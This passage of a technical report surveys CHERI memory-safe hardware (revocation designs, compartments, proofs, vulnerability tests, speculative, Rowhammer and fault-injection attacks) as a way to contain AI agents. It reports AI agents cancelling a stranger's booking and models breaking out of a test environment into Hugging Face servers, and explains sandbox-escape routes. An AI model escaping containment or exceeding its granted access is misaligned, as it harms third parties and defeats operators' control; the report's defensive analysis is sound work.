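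Both versions guarantee that an old pointer cannot reach a new object in the same memory. They do not stop a program from using the old pointer while the memory is in quarantine. In *PICASSO*, Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues (2026) ran Cornucopia on the use-after-free cases in Juliet, a collection of small faulty programs from NIST. Cornucopia detected none of them in its normal configuration and all of them when it swept after every free, which is far too slow for normal use.

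That result understates Cornucopia's protection, because most use-after-free exploits rely on an old pointer reaching a new object, which Cornucopia always prevents. The remaining gap matters when freed memory still holds something important. In *PoisonCap*, Wang, Rugg and colleagues (2026) added CHERI protection to one of the allocators in the database SQLite. They found that the allocator kept its own records inside freed blocks, where a write through an old pointer could corrupt them.

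A bigger limitation for containment is that these systems protect only the heaps of user programs. Wang, Rugg and colleagues (2026) say in *CHERI-D* that their design, like earlier work, leaves kernel memory for later. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a use-after-free in the host kernel. It could cover QEMU, which runs as a user program.

### What the 2026 designs add

Sweeps substantially slow programs that constantly allocate and free memory. The usual example is omnetpp, a network simulator in the SPEC benchmark suite, which makes about 130 million allocations in the version researchers run. Cornucopia swept memory 2,792 times during one run. In Gülmez and colleagues' PICASSO tests, Cornucopia also cut the number of transactions a PostgreSQL database could process by 23.1%, and the slowest 1% of transactions took more than four times as long.

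Researchers published several alternatives in 2026. All of them disable old pointers to an object as soon as the program frees it, and they differ mainly in where they record that the object was freed.

PICASSO gives each allocation an identification number, which its capabilities carry in an enlarged object-type field. It also brings back a small table, with one bit per number to show whether the object still exists. Freeing the object flips its bit, which disables every copy of its capabilities at once, so the allocator can reuse the memory immediately. The field has 21 bits, enough for about two million numbers, so the table takes only 256 kilobytes. The system still has to sweep when it runs out of numbers, but this is rare. It happened 76 times for omnetpp and never for most of the other benchmarks. PostgreSQL's throughput fell by 6.2%. The fixed supply of numbers also limits how many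 objects can exist at once. Wang and colleagues report in the CHERI-D paper that PICASSO could not complete a larger omnetpp run, which had about 2.17 million live objects at one time.

PoisonCap marks the freed memory itself. The allocator fills it with tagged values that make the processor refuse access. Each value records the bounds of the freed object, and a capability with wider bounds can still access the memory. Programs such as PostgreSQL and the Apache web server take large blocks from the system and divide them up with their own allocators. Cornucopia cannot detect when such a program frees a piece of a block. With PoisonCap, the inner allocator can mark the piece as freed and still manage the block, because its own capability covers the whole block.

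PoisonCap can also stop programs from reading memory they have not yet written to. A flaw of this kind provided the leak in Calif's exploit against Apple's kernel. But CheriBSD's existing software does not yet run properly with this option on, because much of it copies partly filled buffers. PoisonCap keeps the quarantine and the sweeps, so it is about as slow as a version of Cornucopia that also erases freed memory.

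The PoisonCap prototype traps forbidden reads but silently cancels forbidden writes. A cancelled write does not damage memory, but it leaves no crash to investigate for an operator watching for attacks, and a read that follows immediately may still receive the cancelled value. CHERI-D treats its smallest objects the same way by default, although software can choose a stricter mode.

CHERI-D stores a one-byte number next to each object, just outside the bounds of the program's capability. The capability carries a matching number, and the processor compares the two on each access. Freeing the object increases the stored number, so old pointers no longer match. Unlike memory tagging, CHERI-D never reuses a number while old pointers to that memory exist. After 254 uses, it quarantines the memory until a sweep has removed the old pointers. The omnetpp benchmark needed 12 sweeps.

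CHERI-D covers only objects of up to four kilobytes. Most objects are that small, but larger ones can take up most of the memory. In a SQLite test, larger objects accounted for more than 99% of the heap, and the number of sweeps fell only from 267 to 242. *CHERI-D Reincarnate* (Wang, Woodruff and Moore, 2026), a draft from September, raises the limit to one gigabyte. It also gives each object a second number to switch to when the first runs out, so its memory rarely has to go into quarantine. With these changes, the same SQLite test needed at most one sweep.

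The draft also describes a problem with running PICASSO and the original CHERI-D on several processor cores. Each core keeps its own copies of recently used numbers or table entries. If one core frees an object, another may still accept an old pointer to it because its copy is out of date. Researchers had tested both designs only on a single core, where this cannot happen. Reincarnate removes the outdated copies, and it caught the old pointers in a two-core test. Machines that host agents have many cores, so without such a fix neither earlier design would give a deterministic guarantee on them.

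The other gap was the stack, where a pointer to a function's local variable may survive after the function returns and the variable ceases to exist. The PICASSO paper left this out of scope, citing earlier work that called such bugs unlikely to be exploitable. *FRESCO* (Gülmez, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view, citing continuing reports of serious stack flaws and AI agents that automate exploit development. It extends PICASSO's numbers to function calls, so that a pointer stops working when the function that created its target returns. Programs call functions far more often than they allocate memory, so the compiler works out which functions could let a pointer escape and numbers only those. FRESCO also divides memory into segments, each with its own two million numbers. It still misses pointers to variables that expire partway through a function.

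| Design | What it adds to Cornucopia Reloaded | Average slowdown on SPEC | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornucopia Reloaded | (Baseline) | 11% to 13% | Old pointers work until the next sweep |
| PICASSO | Blocks old pointers at once | 5% to 6% | About two million live objects |
| PoisonCap | Blocks old pointers at once; covers inner allocators and, optionally, unfilled memory | About the same as Cornucopia with erasure | Keeps quarantine and sweeps |
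| CHERI-D | Blocks old pointers at once | 1.6% | Objects up to 4 kilobytes |
| CHERI-D Reincarnate | As CHERI-D, for objects up to 1 gigabyte and several cores | 1.7%, or 2.5% to 3.2% with multi-core support | Tested on two cores at most |
| FRESCO | Blocks old pointers at once; covers returned functions' variables | 4% | More memory; slower on some server programs |

The ranges for Cornucopia and PICASSO come from two teams that measured the same designs. Their results differed more on individual programs. Cornucopia, for example, slowed omnetpp by 268% in the PICASSO tests and by 105% in the CHERI-D tests. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, especially since each team was testing its own design against its rivals'. SPEC averages also don't show how much these designs slow servers. FRESCO reduced the throughput of gRPC, a system for exchanging requests between programs,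 by 16.7%, slightly more than Cornucopia did, while PICASSO reduced it by 2.9%.

All these slowdowns are relative to a CHERI processor without temporal protection, so they exclude any slowdown from CHERI itself. The processors were prototypes on reprogrammable chips running at 25 megahertz, about a hundredth of Morello's speed. Fetching data from main memory takes many more cycles on a fast processor, so designs that add a lot of memory traffic would probably show larger slowdowns there. Cornucopia would probably be affected most, because it raised traffic by 176% in the CHERI-D tests, compared with 36.5% for PICASSO and 11.1% for CHERI-D.

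### Compartments and sealing

Capabilities can limit the damage from mistakes in trusted code, and they can also confine untrusted code. A compartment is a part of a program that can access only the memory for which it has been given capabilities. It cannot forge new capabilities or widen those it has, so the limit holds even if an attacker can run arbitrary instructions inside the compartment.

Compartments bear more directly on isolation than bug prevention does. Bounds checks and revocation each stop a particular kind of error, whereas a compartment limits the consequences of any error inside it, including logic mistakes and kinds of flaw that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose QEMU ran its floppy-disk code in a compartment that held capabilities only for the emulated drive's own data. An attacker who took over that code, through VENOM or any other bug, could corrupt the drive but not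 the rest of QEMU.

On Morello, Ferraro and colleagues separated the code that handles network traffic from the application that uses it, so that a buffer overflow in the networking code could not corrupt the application (*CAPIO*, 2025).

When one compartment calls another, the called compartment needs access to its own data, which the caller must not have. This is a problem if authority can never grow, and CHERI solves it with sealed capabilities. The holder of a sealed capability can pass it on but cannot change it or use it to access memory. A compartment gives its callers two sealed capabilities of the same object type, one for its code and one for its data. On the RISC-V version of CHERI, a single instruction checks that the types match, unseals both and jumps to the code. The caller can enter only at the point the compartment chose, and the data becomes accessible only once the compartment's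 own code is running. Software can unseal a capability in other ways only if it holds a separate capability that authorises this.

Operating systems already isolate programs by giving each process its own address tables, but Chrome's developers found that the overhead is too high to do this for every task. Compartments can share one set of tables, which makes it practical to divide software into much smaller parts.

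How well a compartment is confined still depends on the capabilities it receives. If the designer gives it a capability to write to the records that define the sandbox, the hardware will allow it to change them. Lending memory is also risky without revocation, because a compartment that receives a buffer for one task can keep a copy of the capability and use it later. Capabilities control access to memory, so if a compartment can request files through the kernel, the kernel must reject requests for files the compartment should not access.

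### What the proofs establish

Tests cannot show that a compartment holds against every possible program. Researchers have therefore proved it mathematically for several CHERI designs. The main property is called reachable capability monotonicity. Consider everything a piece of running code could get hold of: the capabilities in its registers, those it can load from memory, and any it could make from these by narrowing or unsealing. Then let the code run any instructions at all. Until control passes to another compartment or to the operating system, the code cannot reach any authority that it could not reach at the start:

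reach(*s*ₙ) ⊆ reach(*s*₀)

Here *s*₀ is the machine's starting state and *s*ₙ is its state after *n* instructions. Like Moon and Varshney's proof about agent frameworks, the theorem assumes nothing about who or what chooses the actions, so it covers code that an AI agent writes.

Nienhuis and colleagues proved the property in 2020 for CHERI-MIPS, an early research version with a specification of about 6,000 lines. Bauereiss and colleagues proved it for Morello two years later. Arm's specification for Morello is 62,000 lines long, and the team translated it automatically into the language of Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. To keep the work manageable, they identified four simple properties that together imply the theorem and showed that every instruction has them. The main proof took two people about 24 months of combined work. The team worked while Arm was still designing the chip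 and found several bugs early enough for Arm to fix them.

The Morello theorem applies only until control passes to another compartment. A confined program might call a trusted component that mistakenly returns too broad a capability. *Morello-Cerise* (Hammond, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) uses a full-scale model of Morello's instructions to prove that one example component's private state stays protected while arbitrary untrusted code runs around it. This is closer to what a sandbox needs, but each new component could contain its own mistakes and would need its own proof.

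### What the proofs assume

Bauereiss and colleagues set out the limits of their theorem in detail. It applies to a real machine only if the following are true:

- Arm's specification, and its translation into Isabelle, describe the instructions correctly. The team did not prove the translation correct, but used Arm's own tests to check an emulator generated from the same model.
- The chip does what the specification requires.
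- The software that manages the address tables is correct, the special instructions for creating capabilities from nothing are switched off, and nobody has attached a debugger.
- Nothing leaks through timing or power use, which the specification does not describe.
- Interactions between cores do not break the rules. The proof considers one sequence of instructions at a time, although the team expects the result to carry over.

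Other researchers have worked on some of these assumptions. *VeriCHERI* (2024) checks a processor's detailed circuit description instead of its instruction set, so the proof is closer to the physical chip. It proves a weaker form of monotonicity, that a task's total access never grows, and does not check each capability separately. *CHERI under Fault Injection* examines the effects of hardware faults, and *SCHERI* proposes a CHERI processor that protects secrets during speculative execution.

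The assumption about privileged software matters most for containment. *CAPIO* notes that sealed capabilities on Morello remain unforgeable even if the kernel has vulnerabilities. That is true of the capability itself, but a capability contains a virtual address, and the kernel's address tables determine which physical memory it refers to. An attacker who can rewrite the tables can make a valid capability point to someone else's data. If the kernel is one large program with access to its own tables, any flaw that memory safety does not stop, such as a use-after-free, could let an attacker do this. Designers could reduce the risk by dividing the kernel into compartments and letting only a small one change the tables.

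## How has CHERI performed when tested against real vulnerabilities?

Some studies have judged which known vulnerabilities CHERI would stop. Others have tried to break into CHERI systems or triggered real flaws on them. CHERI stopped nearly every spatial memory error in these tests, as designed. The results were weaker for use-after-free errors in the kernel, where the software for revoking old pointers does not exist yet, and for compartments that hold hostile code.

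### Recompiling a program and dividing it

The simpler way to use CHERI is to recompile a program so that every pointer becomes a capability. This protects a program with coding mistakes from an attacker who can only send it input. It does much less against hostile code already running inside the program, because that code can use any capability it finds there. Stopping hostile code requires dividing the program into compartments. Watson and colleagues' 2024 article describes this as a change of adversary, from an "imperfect programmer" to a "malicious programmer".

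An AI agent can be either kind of adversary. Its code sends input to the kernel when it makes a system call, and recompiling the kernel guards against the kernel developers' mistakes. A service that ran the agent's code in the same process as its own trusted code would need compartments.

### Microsoft's estimate

*Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* (Joly, ElSherei and Amar, 2020) assessed all the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to Microsoft in 2019. (An ISA, or instruction set architecture, is the set of instructions a processor offers and the rules they follow.) It concluded that recompiling for CHERI, combined with other mitigations, would have deterministically stopped at least two thirds of them. Microsoft was a partner in the Morello project, so the review was not entirely independent.

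The estimate depends heavily on temporal safety. According to Microsoft Security Response Center's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022), spatial protection and existing mitigations would have stopped about 43% of the vulnerabilities. Adding heap temporal safety, which was still in development, would have raised this to almost 70%. Other mitigations also account for some of the protection. For example, Watson and colleagues note that Microsoft's analysis assumed software would keep clearing memory before use.

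Microsoft's 2022 post describes these percentages as shares of all vulnerabilities submitted to the company, while its 2020 summary refers only to memory-safety vulnerabilities. The 2020 wording is probably correct, since Watson and colleagues describe the result the same way. If memory errors made up about 70% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities, as the company reported in 2019, CHERI would have stopped a little under half of all the vulnerabilities with temporal safety and about 30% without it.

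Joly and Amar (2021), in a talk also titled *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, expected four classes of attack to remain: use-after-free, double free (releasing the same object twice), type confusion and the use of uninitialised memory. Catching an overflow inside a single object requires an extra compiler setting. They expected the remaining bugs to be significantly harder to exploit. Attackers usually try to turn a bug into the ability to read and write any address, but on CHERI they can only reuse existing capabilities, and no ordinary capability covers the whole address space.

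Microsoft's team also showed that exploitation was still possible. They attacked the JavaScript engine of WebKit, a browser engine, on CheriBSD running in an emulator. They added a use-after-free bug on the stack and used it to run a command of their choice. They also found that a known technique for exploiting a real flaw in the JavaScript engine still worked. The engine's memory allocator returned capabilities that covered 16 kilobytes instead of a single object, so the hardware enforced the wrong bounds. A development version of the engine corrected this.

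Watson and colleagues say Microsoft's attack on WebKit informed their decision to seal every pointer that controls which code runs next. They also report that participants in a crowd-sourced attack exercise, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, found two vulnerabilities in the prototype's trusted software.

### Kernel vulnerabilities

Microsoft's list covered all its products, but the kernel matters most for containing an agent. *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 338 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and 101 in FreeBSD's. At least two people analysed each vulnerability and judged whether recompiling the kernel for CHERI would block it, with and without revocation of pointers to freed memory. The researchers work at the University of Utah and are not among CHERI's developers.

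| Effect of the flaw | Number | Blocked without revocation | Blocked with revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object's bounds | 94 | Yes | Yes |
| Use of an invalid pointer, usually a null pointer | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Use-after-free | 113 | No | Yes |
| Use of uninitialised memory | 31 | No | No |
| Double free | 14 | No | No |
| Breach of access rules | 36 | No | No |
| Resource leak, hang or forced crash | 62 | No | No |
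| Other | 29 | No | No |
| Total blocked | | 154 (35%) | 267 (61%) |

The lower total applies to the current system, because the CheriBSD kernel has no revocation. Li and colleagues are unsure whether kernel revocation can be made practical. Kernels allocate and free memory constantly (Linux does so for every network packet), so searching for pointers to freed memory could slow them too much.

Both percentages need adjusting to show how much CHERI would help with containment. Using a null pointer normally causes a crash on any processor, so CHERI adds little in most of those 60 cases. The 62 leaks, hangs and forced crashes can bring a machine down, but they don't let an agent escape. Excluding both groups leaves 317 flaws, of which CHERI would block 94 (30%) without revocation and 207 (65%) with it. These figures are rough, since some invalid pointers give access to sensitive kernel data.

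The classification also assumes that the kernel sets bounds correctly, and CheriBSD does not always set them tightly. Its kernel has a function that returns a capability for all of physical memory. Li and colleagues counted 401 uses of this function and found that the developers had converted 107 of them to a safer version that covers only one page. A logic error near one of the remaining uses could give an attacker a capability so broad that a bounds check would stop very little.

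### The FreeBSD flaw

In April 2026, CHERI's developers tested a newly published kernel flaw on a working system. The flaw, CVE-2026-4747, is a stack buffer overflow that Anthropic's model Claude found. It is in a kernel module that network file servers use to authenticate clients, and an attacker could use it to take over a server remotely. FreeBSD (2026) released fixes on 26 March.

CheriBSD contains the same code. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) reports that a researcher in Cambridge's CHERI group studied the public exploits and wrote a program that carries out their first step, the overflow. The processor raised a bounds violation before the overflow could corrupt any memory, so the result was a crash instead of a remote takeover.

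Davis says this lowers the severity from Critical to High, but other ratings put the original flaw at High. Anthropic's record of the flaw, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* (2026), lists that rating from both Claude and the software's maintainer. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026) lists a score of 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, which is also High.

The disagreement may be about whether the attacker needs an account on the server. The score of 8.8 assumes a low level of access. Under the same formula, a takeover that needed no access would score 9.8 (Critical) and a crash would score 7.5 (High), which matches Davis's labels. If the attacker needs access, reducing the takeover to a crash lowers the score from 8.8 (High) to 6.5 (Medium). CHERI's effect is about the same in both cases.

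Testing only the first step is not a serious limitation, because the rest of the attack depended on the overflow. It matters more that CHERI developers tested a single bug, of a kind that CHERI should always catch. The test confirmed that a recompiled kernel works as designed against such a bug, but one test is not enough to estimate how many other kernel bugs CHERI would stop. For example, an attack using a use-after-free in the same kernel might well have succeeded.

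The crash also stopped the whole kernel and everything else on the machine. Davis suggests that dividing the kernel into compartments might let the faulty module fail by itself, an approach the CHERI team is still researching.

### A web server with planted flaws

A security researcher who writes as roundofthree tested a wider range of bugs on a Morello board. The bugs came from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for AI systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. The organisers had planted them in a version of nginx, a widely used web server, and based most of them on real flaws. Robert Watson, who leads CHERI research at Cambridge, reviewed the write-up.

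roundofthree recompiled nginx for CHERI and triggered 13 of the 14 published flaws. The other was in code that runs only on Linux. The recompiled server also crashed on two overflows that were missing from the official list. Of these 15 flaws, CHERI trapped 11 immediately, including all the overflows. It did not immediately trap three use-after-free errors and a double free.

The write-up counts all 15 as mitigated, but its definition of "mitigated" includes flaws whose impact CHERI only reduces. One of the use-after-free errors could still leak privileged information before the system revoked the old pointer. In another post, roundofthree had described an exploit that gave full control of an ordinary nginx server. It placed a new object in freed memory while an old pointer to that memory still worked, which revocation prevents.

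Recompiling alone would have given weaker protection. Like the JavaScript engine, nginx has its own memory allocator, and roundofthree had to change it so that it set bounds around each allocation. Without that change, a capability would have covered a whole region of memory, and an overflow from one object into the next could have gone undetected.

### Hostile code in a compartment

In *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues (2026) tested compartments on Morello boards. They assumed that an attacker controls one library in a larger program, perhaps by tampering with a software package, and that the library is confined to its own compartment. The attacker can run any code in the library and call common shared functions, and aims to read or change data belonging to the rest of the program. They excluded attacks that use system calls directly.

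They found four weaknesses on Morello Linux. Two of them also worked on CheriBSD, even with its compartment and revocation features switched on:

| Weakness | Morello Linux | CheriBSD with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities left on a stack that compartments share | Works | Blocked, because each compartment gets its own stack |
| Overly broad capabilities from the dynamic linker, which loads libraries | Works | Works |
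| Capabilities left in freed heap memory | Works | Works |
| Old pointers to freed heap memory | Works | Blocked by revocation |

In a demonstration on CheriBSD, the malicious library obtained a private encryption key from the main program.

Guzairov and colleagues blame the operating systems, compilers and linkers, not the architecture. The evidence supports this, because the library used valid capabilities that trusted software had given it or left within its reach, and never forged or widened one.

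The result is also consistent with the proof about Morello. The theorem does not cover a secret that the code can already reach when it starts, as may happen with a shared stack, and it stops applying once the code calls a trusted component such as the linker. A single mistake in either place can break the isolation, because one capability may give access to memory that contains many more.

The proposed fixes are software changes. The linker could seal the data it returns. Allocators could clear memory before reusing it, though this would reduce speed, or trusted and untrusted code could use separate allocators. CheriBSD's library compartments are still experimental, and Morello Linux has no built-in equivalent, so later versions may do better. Still, the attacker in the study could run any code inside a compartment, which is very close to a coding agent's position, and simple attacks were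 enough to escape.

### Gaps in the testing

None of these studies included an attack on a hypervisor, the layer on which many cloud sandboxes for agents depend. An adapted version of bhyve, FreeBSD's hypervisor, would be a suitable target because it can run CHERI virtual machines on CheriBSD. Li and colleagues note that bhyve keeps its own root capabilities, which give wide access to the address space, so the code that derives narrower capabilities from them would deserve particular scrutiny. The conference and journal papers in the University of Cambridge's *CHERI Publications*, the latest from October 2025, include no trial of a full hypervisor under sustained attack, and no newer public study appears to have attempted one.

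Compartments inside a general-purpose kernel are also largely untested. *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* (2024), a survey, found that the CheriBSD kernel used capabilities for all its pointers but was not divided into compartments. The survey identified no such division in the Linux port either. The tests of library compartments therefore give little idea of how well a divided kernel would contain an agent that had taken over one part of it.

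Some research has examined hardware faults, but only in simulation. *CHERI under Fault Injection* injected faults into an emulated processor and defeated CHERI's protection in all four classes of attack it tried. The attacks corrupted the data inside capabilities, skipped checks or altered the record of which memory to revoke. The results don't show how easily an attacker could cause such faults in a real chip.

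CHERI has also had far less attention from attackers than Apple's memory tagging has. Morello is a research prototype produced in limited numbers, so the absence of known attacks by criminals or spies is very little evidence that CHERI is secure. A more informative test would give skilled attackers, including AI agents, full control of a virtual machine on a CHERI host, the hypervisor's source code, and several months to try to escape.

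## Which failures can memory-safe hardware not prevent?

Memory-safe hardware checks whether a program's pointer permits it to access an address, but an attacker who controls a virtual machine may be able to break isolation while every such check passes. Software may grant access that it should have refused. Secrets can leak through timing, and memory can change without anyone writing to it. Devices can access memory without going through the processor. A check can also crash the machine even when it works correctly.

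### Errors of logic, permission and configuration

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, lists three incidents from a six-week period ending in August 2026 in which AI agents harmed outsiders. In most of them, the agent used network access that people had given it on purpose or left open by mistake, rather than breaking out of a sandbox. CoSAI chose the cases to illustrate an argument, so they don't show how common such failures are compared with memory errors.

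In one case, an agent booking a gym class cancelled a stranger's reservation because the booking service let it cancel reservations without checking whose they were. CoSAI treats this as a failure of authority and not of containment, because the agent used only a service it was allowed to use. The first premise of the containment argument, that the policy permits only what its authors want, was false in this case. Memory-safe hardware would not prevent the cancellation, because the program that owns the reservation record makes the change through valid memory writes.

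CoSAI recommends that when one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent's authority should be no broader than the first's. CHERI enforces a very similar rule for capabilities, but only for memory addresses. Software has to enforce it for reservations, files and accounts.

OpenAI (2026) reports that in July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages. NCSC-NL (2026), an advisory from the Dutch national cyber security centre, lists the classes of flaw that the vendor then fixed in this program, including missing permission checks, faulty signature verification and unsafe handling of file paths. None of the listed classes is a memory error, though the advisory doesn't cover the later steps of the break-in.

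Sandboxes also have logic errors. Smalley reported in October 2026 (*Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*) that a security company had found a network-filtering flaw in a widely used sandbox that could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations.

These failures are also harder to notice than blocked memory accesses, because a blocked access usually crashes something, while a wrong permission lets every operation succeed. CoSAI reports that Anthropic found its own incidents only by reviewing 141,006 past evaluation runs, and that the affected organisations had not noticed them either. CoSAI recommends automatically testing before each run that the sandbox enforces its policy.

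### Leaks through shared hardware

Spectre attacks recover secrets from traces that remain in the processor after it discards speculative work. *Triosecuris* (2026), which proposes a defence against one type of speculative attack, notes that an attacker can detect these traces by measuring execution time, from another process or even remotely.

Suppose a kernel function looks up an entry in a table of 100 entries, after checking that the requested position is in range. If an agent makes many valid requests, the processor starts predicting that the check will succeed. The agent then requests a position far beyond the end of the table. Before the check finishes, the processor acts on its prediction, reads whatever is stored at that position, and may use that value to choose the next address to load. When the check fails, the processor discards this work and the kernel returns an error. But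 the last load has left a trace in the cache, at a location that depends on the secret value.

Isolation doesn't prevent leaks through speculative execution because it controls only what a program can officially read and write. In such a leak, the kernel never returns the secret, and every access the processor completes is legal. Virtual machines that share cores with the hypervisor are exposed to the same leaks, which Guillotine avoids by running the two on separate cores. Speculation can also undermine pointer authentication and memory tagging by revealing their codes and tags, as PACMAN and TikTag showed.

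Exposure to timing attacks is greatest when untrusted programs share an address space. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes Cloudflare Workers, a cloud service that runs several thousand customers' scripts in a single process because switching between processes is slow. Cloudflare gives scripts only one timing function and a single thread, so they can't use a second thread as a clock. It also monitors the processor's performance counters for signs of an attack. The paper's attack uses a remote timer to leak data more efficiently than earlier researchers had expected. They had thought that an attack slow enough to avoid detection would leak about one bit an hour, which is useless to a script that can run for only 30 seconds. CHERI compartments could face the same risk, because they too can share an address space.

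### Safe speculation for CHERI

Fuchs notes in a 2025 thesis, *Toward transient-execution attack mitigations on CHERI*, that CHERI's designers did not have speculative attacks in mind when they created its instruction set. In *Safe Speculation for CHERI* (2024), Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues proposed a rule for processor designers, the Capability Speculation Contract. Under this rule, a processor may access memory during speculation only with the authority of capabilities in the program's committed registers, whose values the processor is certain to keep, or capabilities that the program could load from memory by starting from those.

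The processor may still guess values, as long as it does not use an unauthorised guess to access memory. In the kernel example, the capability for the table ends at the last entry, so the speculative read beyond it would never happen and would leave no trace. Designers therefore don't have to find and close every side channel, a task that Fuchs and colleagues think may be impossible.

CHERI-Toooba, a research processor, was tested against the contract. Each test gave the processor a capability for one word of memory, loaded that word into the cache, and then ran a random series of capability instructions. Any further cache miss meant that the processor had tried to read memory it was not authorized to read. Of 2,000 runs, 2.55% exposed a violation. A second test checked whether the processor would speculatively run instructions outside the current code bounds and found violations in 0.35%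 of runs.

The first group of violations arose because the processor passed on the result of an illegal capability operation before it had finished checking the operation, which let a program briefly use a forged capability. In a demonstration on CheriBSD, one part of a program read a secret belonging to another part without a capability for it, at about 1.4 bytes a second and with no errors. The prototype ran on a slow, reprogrammable chip, and Fuchs and colleagues expect such an attack to be much faster on a commercial processor.

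Both problems were fixed with little loss of speed. An illegal operation now clears the validity tag at once, instead of raising an exception later, so the processor cannot pass on a usable forgery. This did not slow the prototype, though a faster chip may need extra time for some rare operations. To fix the second problem, the processor proceeds as if each jump stays within the current code bounds and discards its work if the jump does not. This slowed SPEC programs by 3.43% on average.

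The draft CHERI standard for RISC-V includes the first change. Morello's designers had already made the same choice for other reasons, but Morello can still speculatively run code outside the current bounds. Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge their testing was not exhaustive.

*SCHERI* points out that the contract stops a hostile program from speculatively reading outside its sandbox, but doesn't stop trusted code from leaking a secret it is allowed to read, such as an encryption key. Programmers try to prevent these leaks by writing constant-time code, whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on the secret, but speculation can send the processor down a path where they do depend on it. An agent's host needs protection against both kinds of leak if its kernel or hypervisor handles keys.

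The *SCHERI* design tracks which data is secret and limits how secrets can affect speculation. The paper proves, for a mathematical model of the processor, that constant-time code stays constant-time during speculation. It also demonstrates two attacks on the prototype of BLACKOUT, an earlier CHERI design meant to protect secrets in a similar way, which shows why such a proof is useful.

Neither design is likely to be a permanent fix. Fuchs's thesis notes that researchers have found new speculative attacks every year since the first ones. *CCX* (2026), a system for running protected programs on Arm processors, warns that most modern hardware countermeasures to such leaks have proved insufficient over time.

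### Rowhammer

Rowhammer works because a memory chip stores bits as small electric charges, and opening one row slightly disturbs the charges in the rows beside it. If a program makes the chip open a row often enough between refreshes, some bits in the neighbouring rows can change. The program accesses only its own memory, so its pointers have valid signatures, matching tags and correct bounds. The bits that change may belong to another virtual machine or to the host kernel.

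*Thunderhammer* (2025) describes how attackers adapted to the main defence. DDR4 chips detect rows that are opened unusually often and refresh the rows beside them. They can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers used more rows at once. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) cites a successful attack on newer DDR5 chips.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to detect and repair a small number of bit flips. It helps, but *GPUThor* (2026) describes an attack on graphics processors that have it. *GPUThor* also cites Siloz, a system that keeps virtual machines in physically separate parts of memory so they can't disturb each other's rows.

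None of the three hardware protections detects a flipped bit in ordinary data, such as a permission flag. They are more likely to detect a flip in a pointer. If one bit of a signed pointer's address changes, the authentication code will almost certainly be wrong. With memory tagging, the altered address often leads to a block with a different tag. CHERI blocks an altered address that falls outside the capability's bounds, but a flip can also change the bounds or the validity tag.

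### CHERI under fault injection

CHERI's specification excludes physical attacks from its threat model. *CHERI under Fault Injection*, a 2026 master's thesis by Eva Sophia Schreyer at the Swedish university KTH and the company Ericsson, examined what happens if they occur. Schreyer extended an emulator of a CHERI-RISC-V processor so that she could cause a chosen fault at a chosen moment, then tried attacks that CHERI would normally block. Some faults flipped a bit in memory, which stayed wrong until something overwrote it. Others made the processor skip the check before a single write.

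| Attack | Bit flips needed | What the flips changed |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a pointer | 1 | Validity tag |
| Buffer overflow | 1 | Bounds |
| Redirecting the program's execution | 1 or 2 | Bounds, and in one version the validity tag |
| Data-only attack | 1 | Bounds |
| Use-after-free | 1 | The bitmap that marks freed memory |

Skipped checks also let an attacker redirect execution and carry out data-only attacks, in the best case with a single fault. In the use-after-free attack, the fault erased the record that the program had freed an object, without touching any capability. The revocation sweep therefore left the old pointer working, and the allocator gave the same memory to a new object, so the old pointer could still reach memory that revocation is meant to protect.

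These numbers are lower bounds. Schreyer assumed an attacker who knows the program's memory layout and can flip a chosen bit, and she turned off address randomisation. The emulator did not model error-correcting memory, which might have repaired some flips. Rowhammer is also usually less precise than physical methods such as aiming a laser at an opened chip.

A more elaborate data-only attack failed, partly because CHERI strips the validity tag from any pointer an attacker writes as plain data. Schreyer estimates that restoring the tags would have required at least eight separate faults. On an ordinary processor, attackers can exploit the same kinds of bug without any faults, so CHERI still makes attacks considerably harder.

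Schreyer did not test compartments, but pointer forgery is probably the most serious of these attacks for a compartment that runs an agent's code. The agent can already write any bytes in its own memory, and one flipped validity tag could turn 16 of them into a capability for memory outside the compartment. Schreyer recommends protecting the tags with error-correcting memory or comparing them with a second copy. She also suggests adding an authentication code to each capability, as pointer authentication does for ordinary pointers.

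Bit flips also happen without an attacker. The thesis cites a Mozilla engineer's report that roughly 25,000 of about 470,000 crash reports in one week showed signs of a possible bit flip. An accidental flip is very unlikely to help an agent escape, but it can crash a sandbox or silently corrupt its records.

### Devices and firmware

Network cards, disk controllers and GPUs can read and write main memory by themselves, which is called direct memory access. This saves the processor from copying the data but bypasses the checks that the processor applies to its own instructions. Many servers have a separate unit, the IOMMU, that restricts each device to certain pages of memory. The IOMMU cannot enforce the bounds of individual objects, and it relies on the kernel to configure it correctly. If a faulty driver gives a network card the wrong address within a permitted page, the card will write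 there regardless of the bounds on the driver's pointers.

GPUs matter most for agents that do machine-learning work. They have their own cores, memory and address tables, which the main processor's checks don't cover. According to *Thunderhammer*, researchers flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 GPU from an ordinary user program. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* cites later attacks that used Rowhammer to gain extra privileges on a GPU or to forge its address tables. Devices can also flip bits in main memory. *Thunderhammer* demonstrates this through PCIe and Thunderbolt, two standard connections for devices, and describes earlier attacks that used a network card or a programmable chip.

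Researchers have begun to extend CHERI to devices. The University of Cambridge lists a 2020 proposal to protect direct memory access with capabilities and two 2025 papers, one on compartments for accelerators such as GPUs and one on confining GPU drivers. Confining a driver limits the damage from its bugs, but controlling what the GPU itself accesses requires checks in the GPU or between the GPU and memory.

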